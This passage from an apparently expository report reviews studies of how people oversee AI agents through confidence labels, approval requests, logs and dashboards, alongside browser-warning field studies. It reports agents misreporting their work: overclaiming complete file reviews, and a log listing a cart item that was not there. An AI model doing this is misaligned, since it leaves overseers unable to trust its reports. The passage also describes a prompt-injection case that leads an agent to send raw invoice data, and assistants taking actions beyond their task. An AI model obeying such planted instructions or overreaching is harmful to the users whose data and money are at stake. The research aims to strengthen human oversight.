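With a hedge on every refund, the operator catches four more wrong refunds but delays 36 more customers who are owed money. The operator's criterion has shifted, while sensitivity is unchanged. The change could still be worthwhile if missing a wrong refund is worse than nine needless stops. But a shop that counted only the wrong refunds stopped would think its operator had become better at spotting them.

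Both rows use the same wording, but in the last row the hedge improves the operator's judgement because it appears where the agent is likely to be wrong. This depends on the agent's ability to recognise its own errors.

### What users think "confidence" means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, combined interviews, a survey and an experiment to find out how people use confidence statements from chatbots. They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI every day or every week. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Their interpretations included:

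- the probability that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is correct
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the AI system has already checked its answer.

One participant described the last reading as "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several participants switched between meanings during a single interview. The four readings of "92% confident" lead to different actions when an operator reviews a refund. An operator who thinks 8% of the message is wrong will look for the faulty detail, while one who thinks the agent has checked everything will approve the payment.

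Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. Others objected that a percentage is vague without an explanation of how the system calculated it. They were also far more forgiving of low confidence in a right answer than of high confidence in a wrong one.

The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among their least common ways of checking an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot provided. Nearly 95% checked answers at least sometimes, but only 14 people said they always did.

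### Labels, percentages and sources compared

For the experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. It appeared in one of six forms:

- no indicator
- a "high" or "low" confidence label below the answer
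- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with worded confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated it again. Before they learned this, they gave high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62, a difference of 0.15 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. The confidence indicator's effect was small, but it was about as large as the effect of the answer being right or wrong.

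The format mattered little. Participants trusted the plain labels most and the percentages least, but the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations. The gap may also reflect the numbers the researchers chose, since 85% could seem low to someone who expects "high" confidence to mean nearly certain. One interview participant, asked about medical advice, said, "I would want it to be 100%". Sources with worded confidence scored highest for giving people enough information to judge the answer, ahead of the speech bubble by 0.14 standard deviations. On perceived accuracy and trust, the indicators often did no better than having no indicator.

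Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. Correctness made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations, more than ten times the earlier effect of any indicator. Trust fell more for answers shown with high confidence than with low confidence. Part of that larger fall may be the loss of the initial boost.

Confidence indicators can still do harm, even though their effect vanishes once the operator learns the outcome. An operator has to decide whether to approve a refund before knowing whether it is right, and the indicator does affect judgement at that stage. If the operator never learns the outcome, nothing corrects the first impression.

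Warren and colleagues assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the indicators contained no information about correctness. Their experiment shows that an indicator can shift trust, but not whether an accurate one would help people find errors. Participants also had no decision to make and saw only one answer each, whereas an operator sees hundreds and can learn how often "high confidence" is wrong.

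### Marks on single words, reasoning steps and whole answers

A single figure for a long answer doesn't indicate which part is doubtful. In research published in 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed marks help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before choosing "yes" or "no". One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these displays:

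- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score (relation-level marks)
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain (word-level marks).

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Followed a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
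| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Relation-level | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Word-level | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. The two increases are almost equal, which is consistent with the marks raising trust in general without helping people find errors.

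One possible reason is that the words without shading looked safe. The shading was based on the probability the model gave each word as it wrote, which is not the probability that a statement is true. A model can be almost certain of the next word in a false sentence. In a refund alert, shading on "approximately" would draw the operator's attention away from an unshaded amount that is ten times too high.

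The relation-level diagram, by contrast, reduced outside checking without raising agreement, and participants reported relying more on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. One participant saw no need to verify the answers because the tool had summarised "all key information". Clearer reports of an agent's activity can similarly create false confidence.

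None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The questions may have been too hard, since one participant who reported checking carefully still got only half of them right. The uncertainty scores were also often too low for wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately left them that way to reflect current systems. Better scores might have changed the result. The three displays differed in their graphics and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

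### Hedges on the right outputs

Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges in a setting closer to supervising an agent. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI system tries to pick it from 24 similar pieces. The person can't see which piece the system picks. The researchers showed 210 people in Britain recordings of such exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move. Of the moves shown, 36% were right.

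| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges when the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

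With the original message, which often only repeated their own vague description, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. An exact description let them compare the chosen piece with the one they wanted, and they rejected many more wrong moves without rejecting more right ones. The exact description gave people evidence, much as the $480 refund beside the $48 order does in the refund shop, without making the AI sound less confident.

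Hedges on wrong moves helped further, but the researchers used the correct answers to place them, which no real agent could do. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, people accepted fewer right moves and more wrong moves than with perfectly placed hedges. Acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. Both groups saw the same wording, so the difference came from which moves were hedged.

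A refund agent should therefore describe exactly what it intends to do, even if it can't judge its own uncertainty well. Hedges are worth adding only after the shop has confirmed that they appear more often on wrong refunds than on right ones.

### Saying what to check

Confidence statements can also help operators decide what to check when time is limited. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, gave 18 people long AI-written texts and allowed five checks per text. In one condition, each sentence had a label showing low, medium or high support. In the other, the U-Lens system highlighted specific details, explained what might be wrong with each, and suggested how to check it.

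People wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on details that contained no error when they used the labels, compared with 0.13 when they used U-Lens. They also finished in 22 minutes with U-Lens instead of 29. Their judgements were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few participants the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. U-Lens directed people to better places to check, but that doesn't guarantee that they will judge those details correctly.

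Six participants also worried that following the highlights broke up their reading, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. An operator who sees "Check the amount" may stop checking the customer's name. If the agent has often paid the wrong customer, the alert should mention the name too.

### No wording can fix a bad number

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. As Ulmer and colleagues put it, answers with 45% confidence should be correct 45 times out of 100. If only 75 of every 100 refunds marked "92% confident" are correct, clearer wording will help operators understand the figure, but the figure will still be wrong. Adding a range such as "90% to 94%" would make the figure more misleading.

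Even a calibrated figure can't help operators find errors if it is the same for every refund. Poelitz and colleagues therefore measured both calibration and how well confidence separates right from wrong, using 554 puzzle moves by the model GPT-4.1:

| Source of the confidence figure | Average confidence | Moves that were right | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
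| Probability of the piece number as the model wrote it | 97% | 53% | 44 points | 0.64 |
| The same, rescaled using known answers | 53% | 53% | 16 points | 0.62 |
| The model's stated belief, requested separately | 55% | 53% | 15 points | 0.65 |

To find the calibration error, researchers group the moves by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its success rate, and average the gaps. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right move has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were unrelated to whether a move was right.

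Rescaling removed most of the calibration error but did not help separate right moves from wrong ones. A shop could likewise replace the agent's 92% with its actual success rate, which would be more accurate but would not make the agent better at spotting its own errors. On the harder moves in the study with 210 people, the model's stated belief scored exactly 0.5 at telling right moves from wrong ones, which is no better than chance. This helps explain why hedges based on the model's own uncertainty worked so poorly.

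The newer models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had similar trouble. Across all three models, uncertainty separated wrong moves from right ones with a score of only 0.55 to 0.66. The models became less certain when instructions were vague. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, the models tended to settle on one look-alike, and errors rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty barely changed. A refund agent that confuses two customers with similar names might also remain confident, in which case its alert would not reveal the mistake.

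These measurements cover single moves in one puzzle, so they don't show how often a refund agent succeeds or how errors accumulate over a whole task. If each of a refund's four steps, from reading the email to sending the payment, has a 92% chance of success and the errors are independent, the whole refund has only a 72% chance (0.92⁴). Using the one-step figure for the whole refund would overstate its chance of success by 20 percentage points.

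Calibration also varies with the subject and the conversation. Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% in an analysis of five commercial models. A shop therefore has to measure its own agent's calibration on its own refunds, and measure it again when the model or the work changes.

### "92% confident", rewritten

The refund shop could replace "92% confident" with the following message. It is an untested illustration, and its figures are invented:

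> Agent 7 estimates a 92% chance that this email asks for a refund. Of the last 500 emails it rated between 90% and 94%, 430 (86%) asked for one. Agent 7 has not checked whether the shop owes the money or whether $48 is the right amount.

The message specifies what the figure refers to, so the operator has less reason to read it as the chance that the payment is correct. The track record shows that the agent has been somewhat overconfident. The last sentence is for operators who take "confident" to mean "verified", as one interview participant did.

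Two percentages in one message may confuse people. Once the shop has a reliable track record, it could drop the agent's estimate and write "86% of similar emails asked for a refund". It should also link to the order, so that an operator who is prompted to check has the evidence to do so.

The record depends on which emails staff reviewed. If they reviewed only emails that looked suspicious, 86% would probably be too low for ordinary ones. The shop should have staff review a random sample without seeing the agent's rating, and start a new record whenever it changes the model. Until the new sample is large enough, the message should read "No track record yet for this version" instead of showing the old percentage.

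## Experiments on approval requests and reports of agent activity

The alert "Action required: review" is a request for a decision from the refund shop's operator, so it has to do more than report a status ("Refunds completed") or a confidence level ("92% confident"). Researchers have only recently begun to test such requests with people who oversee AI agents. They have also tested the logs and summaries that operators read before deciding.

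### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

An approval request usually shows only the agent's next step, often as a bare command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found complaints about this in 31 of 290 user reports. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Even a clear description of an agent's next step can leave out what makes it dangerous. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent has permission to send email, the auditor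 is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file would break the user's instruction only because of the invoice rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. In the refund shop, a $480 refund on a $48 order is a local violation, while two $48 refunds for the same order are a cumulative one, because each refund matches the order on its own.

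### Four versions of the same request

To find out what helps people catch both kinds, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer saw one version of an approval request and used it to allow or deny 12 actions, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions in all. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents and purchasing. The four versions were:

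- a plain prompt with a short description of the action
- a prompt that also gave the exact details, such as the file and the recipient
- a chronological log, which added the user's original instruction and all earlier events in order of time
- a consequence view, which contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the effect of the pending action.

The consequence view follows four design principles. It repeats the user's restriction word for word, so nobody has to remember it. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient as an independent recorder captured them, and the software checks again if they change after the review. It describes the combined effect of the pending action and the relevant earlier steps in one statement. It links that statement to the events behind it and marks any missing evidence.

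In the invoice example, the statement above the buttons begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction at the top of the screen.

| Version | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Median time |
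|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

The sensitivity and criterion columns are calculated from the approval rates, counting a denied unsafe request as a hit and a denied legitimate request as a false alarm. The calculations pool all decisions within each group, so the results describe the group rather than a typical person.

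People who used the consequence view distinguished unsafe requests from legitimate ones better than people who used the plain prompt, and they also denied requests more readily. Their greater readiness to deny explains only part of the result. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.26 while the criterion fell to 0.19, they would have approved about 33% of unsafe requests and 79% of legitimate ones. They actually approved fewer unsafe requests (24.2%) and more legitimate ones (85.8%).

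The extra denials matter more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose the refund shop's operators receive 1,000 approval requests, of which 10 are unsafe, and respond at the same rates as the volunteers. With the consequence view, they would stop about three more unsafe actions than with the plain prompt, but also hold up about 58 more legitimate ones. That trade is worthwhile if an unsafe action costs thousands of dollars, but not if it costs $40. The rates might also change, since people who almost never see an unsafe request may get used to clicking "allow".

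### Comparing the consequence view with a log

To judge how best to arrange a request, it is fairer to compare the consequence view with the chronological log, which held the same facts, than with the plain prompt, which left out most of them. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt, and only another 8.3 points lower with the consequence view.

That last step amounts to a difference of ten decisions, from 39 unsafe approvals out of 120 with the log to 29 with the consequence view. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the gap was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The arrangement may therefore have made no difference, and with only 20 people per version, the experiment was too small to determine whether it did.

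The evidence on speed is slightly firmer. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence view than with the log, and the interval just excluded zero. They rated the two about equally demanding, at 43 and 44 points on a workload scale, compared with 27 for the plain prompt. A team with a plain prompt should therefore start by adding the missing facts, and can expect each decision to take about twice as long. For the refund shop's 509 daily alerts, a rise from 16 to 33 seconds per decision would add more than two hours of work a day.

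The consequence view did not help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each version. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

The volunteers also saw only accurate statements, which a real monitor can't guarantee. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor behind the consequence view caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised false alerts on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. Half the cases in this test were violations, and about 96% of the monitor's alerts were true. At the refund shop's base rate of violations, only about 2% would be true.

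Software can act on some of these findings without asking anyone. When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block both violations and unknown cases, two small AI agents carried out unsafe actions in 13 of 240 attacks instead of 110. The number of legitimate tasks they finished fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. The drop was much larger when the monitor received incomplete records, because it blocked many harmless actions as "unknown". Hossain and colleagues would send such cases to a person, with a note of the missing evidence.

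### A log with an item that wasn't in the cart

Many operators have no independent record of the agent's actions and rely on the agent's own log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of how people check such logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The employees used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps beside the browser.

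In one task, a participant had the agent add food to an online order. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In another task, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

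Logs and final reports can also mislead by omission. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Operators need a list of the files the agent opened, taken from the computer's records, because they can't find an unread file by reading the report more carefully.

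Participants complained that the Magentic-UI log was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary in their second study. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

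Participants who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's approach seemed sensible. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A refund agent that reads the email, finds the order and sends the payment has also followed a logical plan, even if it misread the amount. If a summary lists only those three steps, the operator can't notice that mistake.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

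For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the log. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original log and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply these counts:

| Measure | Original log | New display |
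|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. When they did catch an error, they were about 40 seconds faster, though with so few participants this could be chance.

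The change in confidence is more worrying. People who wrongly accepted an answer tended to have doubts about it when they used the original log, but with the new display they were as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones. Operators who feel sure about a refund have no reason to open the order or ask a colleague, as they might if they had doubts.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks made people overconfident. The display showed a check mark whenever the agent reported a requirement as met, even if the report was wrong. One participant said of the display that "it just seems like it's 100% confident". In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence view than with the log, but the facts in that experiment came from an independent recorder and were always right.

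No experiment has yet compared check marks based on an agent's own report with check marks based on outside confirmation. Until one does, the refund shop should use a green mark only for what its order monitor or the bank has confirmed. For anything that only the agent has reported, a label like "Agent 7 reports the right customer, not checked" is better.

### "Running", "needs_attention" and "completed"

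An operator with several agents first has to find the one that needs help. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, built a dashboard for developers who run several coding agents at once. Each task has a card with one of three main labels, which the software chooses from the agent's logs:

| Label | What triggers it | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| running | The agent is at work. | A blue label, the files the agent has touched and a one-line summary |
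| needs_attention | The agent has been inactive for a long time, hit an error or asked a question. | A blinking yellow card with a one-line explanation |
| completed | The agent reports that it has finished. | A green label and a prompt to check the result |

The dashboard moves a task to the "Done" column only after the developer accepts it, which separates the agent's report from a person's approval. "Agent reports finished" would still be a clearer label than "completed". The "needs_attention" label covers three problems that need different responses, much like the "Pump Trouble" alarm that control-room guidelines discourage. The one-line explanation largely solves this if it gives the agent's question or error.

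Sixteen developers worked on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes each, one with the dashboard and one without. They completed 0.445 tasks a minute with the dashboard, 63% more than the 0.272 they completed without it. They also rated themselves higher at noticing when an agent had finished, stalled or needed input (6.19 out of 7, compared with 3.63).

Participants' sense of control rose from 3.94 to 4.31, but neither this change nor the change in how well they thought their interventions had redirected the agents was statistically significant. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose the dashboard and three chose their usual tools. A developer can know that an agent has stalled without knowing what is wrong with its code. Some participants also felt they knew less about the work once they no longer had to keep track of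 it themselves, which one described as "giving up my internal representation".

The 63% can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the dashboard also included a planning tool that divided the work among the agents. Long and colleagues checked that participants' finished tasks matched real changes in the code, but they didn't require a code review or measure how many faults participants caught. The experiment therefore supports using such labels to direct attention, but it doesn't show that operators with a dashboard make better decisions about what they find.

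### Asking every time, asking sometimes and setting rules

An organization could also try asking for fewer approvals. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of deciding when an assistant needs permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach: actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

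One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model had decided in advance which actions needed approval. The third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Average number of requests | Overreach approved by participants | Overreach that ran automatically | Overreach blocked |
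|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model decides when to ask | 10 | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 54% | 6% | 40% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people who used the model-led design, but this difference was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group late in the study, but the result was similar without them.

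The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision, which protects users only if they refuse overreach when asked. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had individually approved 133.

It's unclear from Yan's data why people approved so many requests. People who chose "never" for private information didn't receive requests about it, so those who did receive them may have been more permissive to begin with. But that can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes everyone. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

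Approving overreach also wasn't always a mistake, since someone may be glad to have travel insurance they forgot to request. But when participants had said before the task that the assistant should never do something, and that rule later triggered an approval request, they approved the action in 24 of 56 cases.

The wording may have contributed in all three designs. A request such as "Read your recent bank transactions" described the action accurately but did not indicate that it was outside the assigned task. The model-led design requested approval for all seven overreach actions, so a person had allowed each one that went ahead. Opening the request with the original task might have made the mismatch easier to see, though Yan did not test this.

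Participants felt highly in control with all three designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach, so asking operators whether they feel in control is a poor test of an approval request. A session of 18 actions is also too short to show what happens after months of requests. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing code written by AI agents had an approval rate 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

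### Buttons with a stated scope

Many agents offer the buttons "Allow" and "Always Allow". If an operator clicks "Always Allow" when an agent wants to email a brochure, the permission may cover every later email, to any address and with any attachment. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one that covers only messages to a particular recipient.

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) replaced approval buttons such as "Always Allow" with choices that specify which files the agent may use and to whom it may send them. The software prompts the user again only when the agent goes beyond that scope. Sixteen people tried both kinds of request. They gave a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions when it had a stated scope, and in 13.3% when the only standing option was "Always Allow".

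Li and colleagues counted which choices people made but did not measure whether each permission matched what the person wanted. Specific buttons still have a practical advantage, because someone who reads only the button can learn from it what they are allowing. Only 3 of the 16 participants said they normally read permission requests carefully.

### "Action required: review", rewritten

Suppose a customer tells the refund shop that a refund never arrived, and agent 7 proposes sending it again. The message below could replace "Action required: review". It is an illustration, and nobody has tested whether it helps operators make better decisions.

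| Part | Text on the operator's screen |
|---|---|
| Heading | Agent 7 is waiting for you to allow or deny a second refund on order 6120. |
| Original instruction | "Refund each order once, up to the amount paid." |
| Exact action | Send $48 to the card ending in 2210. The bank can't recall the payment. |
| Combined effect | The shop sent $48 for this order at 10:12. This payment would bring the total to $96 on a $48 order. |
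| Unknown | The bank has not confirmed whether the first $48 arrived. |
| Choices | "Send this $48 only", "Don't send", "Ask the bank first". If nobody answers by 17:00, the shop will not send the payment. |

The heading makes clear that the agent has stopped, which "review" did not. The fourth row matters most because the new payment looks correct until the operator sees the earlier one. The sentence about the bank reflects interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which showed that software practitioners care whether they can undo an action as well as whether it matches their request.

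As with other alerts, ordinary software should fill in the details from the shop's and the bank's records. The approval must cover only the action shown on the screen. If the agent changes the amount or the card after the operator clicks "Send this $48 only", the software should block the payment and ask again.

A request this long suits only decisions that need a person. If the bank had confirmed that the first refund arrived, the instruction would rule out a second payment, and the software could block it without asking. The operator is useful here because the bank hasn't answered yet. The request also needs an "Ask the bank first" button, because an operator who could only allow or deny the payment would have to guess whether the first refund arrived.

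## Field studies of browser warnings and prescribing alerts

The experiments on approval requests had at most a few dozen people per version, and a wrong answer had no consequences for the participants. Browser makers and hospitals can study alerts on a much larger scale because their software shows warnings to real users every day and logs what each user does next. Some have changed an alert's wording or design and compared the logs. None of these alerts came from an AI agent, but as with an approval request, a busy person has to decide whether to go ahead.

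### How often people bypass browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted responses to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. A malware warning means a website may install harmful software, and a phishing warning means it may trick people into giving away passwords. Both types of warning rely on a Google list of dangerous sites, and nearly all of these warnings are correct. A connection warning (SSL warning) means the browser can't confirm that it has reached the real website. The cause may be an attacker intercepting the traffic or a badly configured website.

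The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people bypass to reach the website:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People usually heeded every kind of warning except Chrome's connection warning. Laboratory studies of a slightly older Firefox connection warning had found click-through rates of 55% to 80%. Akhawe and Felt cite an exit survey from one of these studies, in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate how often people ignore alerts.

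People bypassed connection warnings, which are often false, more often than malware warnings, which are almost always true. But the logs didn't record which connection warnings were false, so nobody knows how many click-throughs were mistakes.

Users can also disbelieve accurate warnings. Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week, while Firefox's stayed within one percentage point of its average. When a well-known website accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous source, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, while Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users didn't believe a warning about a website they trusted. Operators may likewise dismiss "Agent 7 may be unsafe" if agent 7 has worked well for months. "The customer's email contains instructions addressed to agent 7" identifies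 the source of the danger, and operators can believe it without changing their opinion of the agent.

### Why Chrome's rate was twice Firefox's

Akhawe and Felt considered several explanations for the 37-point gap between the two connection warnings. One was that bypassing Firefox's warning took three clicks, while Chrome's took one. The extra clicks probably explain little of the gap, because about 85% of the people who reached Firefox's last dialog bypassed the warning. Chrome's malware warning also took more clicks to bypass than Firefox's, yet people bypassed it more often.

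Some of the gap came from what each browser counted. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a website, while Chrome repeated its warning at every visit. Suppose someone turns back at a warning for one website but clicks through to another, which they visit nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome nine in ten, or 90%, for the same behaviour. Chrome also didn't let people bypass connection warnings on certain important websites, such as PayPal, so its figures left those warnings out. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this exclusion could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

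The same problem affects comparisons of AI agents. A tool with an "Always Allow" button logs one approval where another tool logs fifty, even if both agents take the same fifty actions.

The design of the warnings mattered too. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, report that when Chrome briefly showed a version of this warning, people heeded 44% of the warnings, compared with about 30% in the earlier study. They attribute a third to a half of the difference in how often users of the two browsers heeded warnings to design.

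People also responded to the reason for a warning when they could see it. Chrome's main text said what was wrong with a site's certificate, a file used to verify the site's identity. Users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognised certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox put the reason behind a "Technical Details" link, which nobody in the sample opened, and in its last dialog, where people confirmed 80% to 88% of exceptions regardless of which of the main errors had occurred. The comparison isn't exact, because the Firefox figures include only people who had already decided to go on. But users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's connection warnings, so a fact that should affect the decision belongs in the main text.

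Chrome users decided fastest about the most common error, an unrecognised certificate issuer. They clicked through about half of these warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue. Familiarity could also explain it, because a website with an unrecognised issuer triggers the warning on every visit, and a regular visitor may know that the site is harmless.

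### A warning that people obeyed but did not understand

Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's connection warning. They wanted people to understand where the threat came from, which data was at risk and how likely a false alarm was. If that failed, they wanted people to at least avoid the website.

The old warning was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and explained the problem in technical terms. The new title was "Your connection is not private", followed by one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The new wording lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade. The old design gave the safe and unsafe choices equal prominence, while the new one had a bright blue button for the safe choice and hid the link to the website behind the word "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated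 design, because it shows people which choice the designers recommend.

They tested text and design on users of pre-release versions of Chrome:

| Text | Design | Warnings shown | Share of warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

The new text alone added 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. If each warning counts as an independent observation, the 95% interval runs from a decrease of about 0.8 points to an increase of about 3.2. The version with the new text also had a slightly larger button for the unsafe choice, which may have hidden a small benefit from the text. The new design added another 26 points. Nobody tested the old text in the new design, so the text might matter more there.

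When Google released the gray version to all users, the share of warnings they heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

Comprehension remained poor with the new text. In an online survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the error while checking email might get malware or might have their email read by a hacker. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 37.7% for the old text and the 50% expected from random guessing. Another question asked which data a hacker could see on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements with either text, and most chose "All of the above". People rated an attack as more likely to succeed when someone was paying bills than when someone was watching films, but they did so with every text.

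People therefore obeyed the new warning far more often but understood it only slightly better. Obedience is enough when stopping is nearly always the right decision, as it is with malware warnings. But connection warnings are often false, and Felt and colleagues couldn't tell whether people heeded true ones more than false ones. In signal detection terms, the new design shifted people's criterion towards stopping, but its effect on their sensitivity is unknown.

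An approval request with a bright "Don't send" button might make operators stop more payments of every kind without making them better at judging refunds. Showing "I'm not sure" on every refund might have the same effect.

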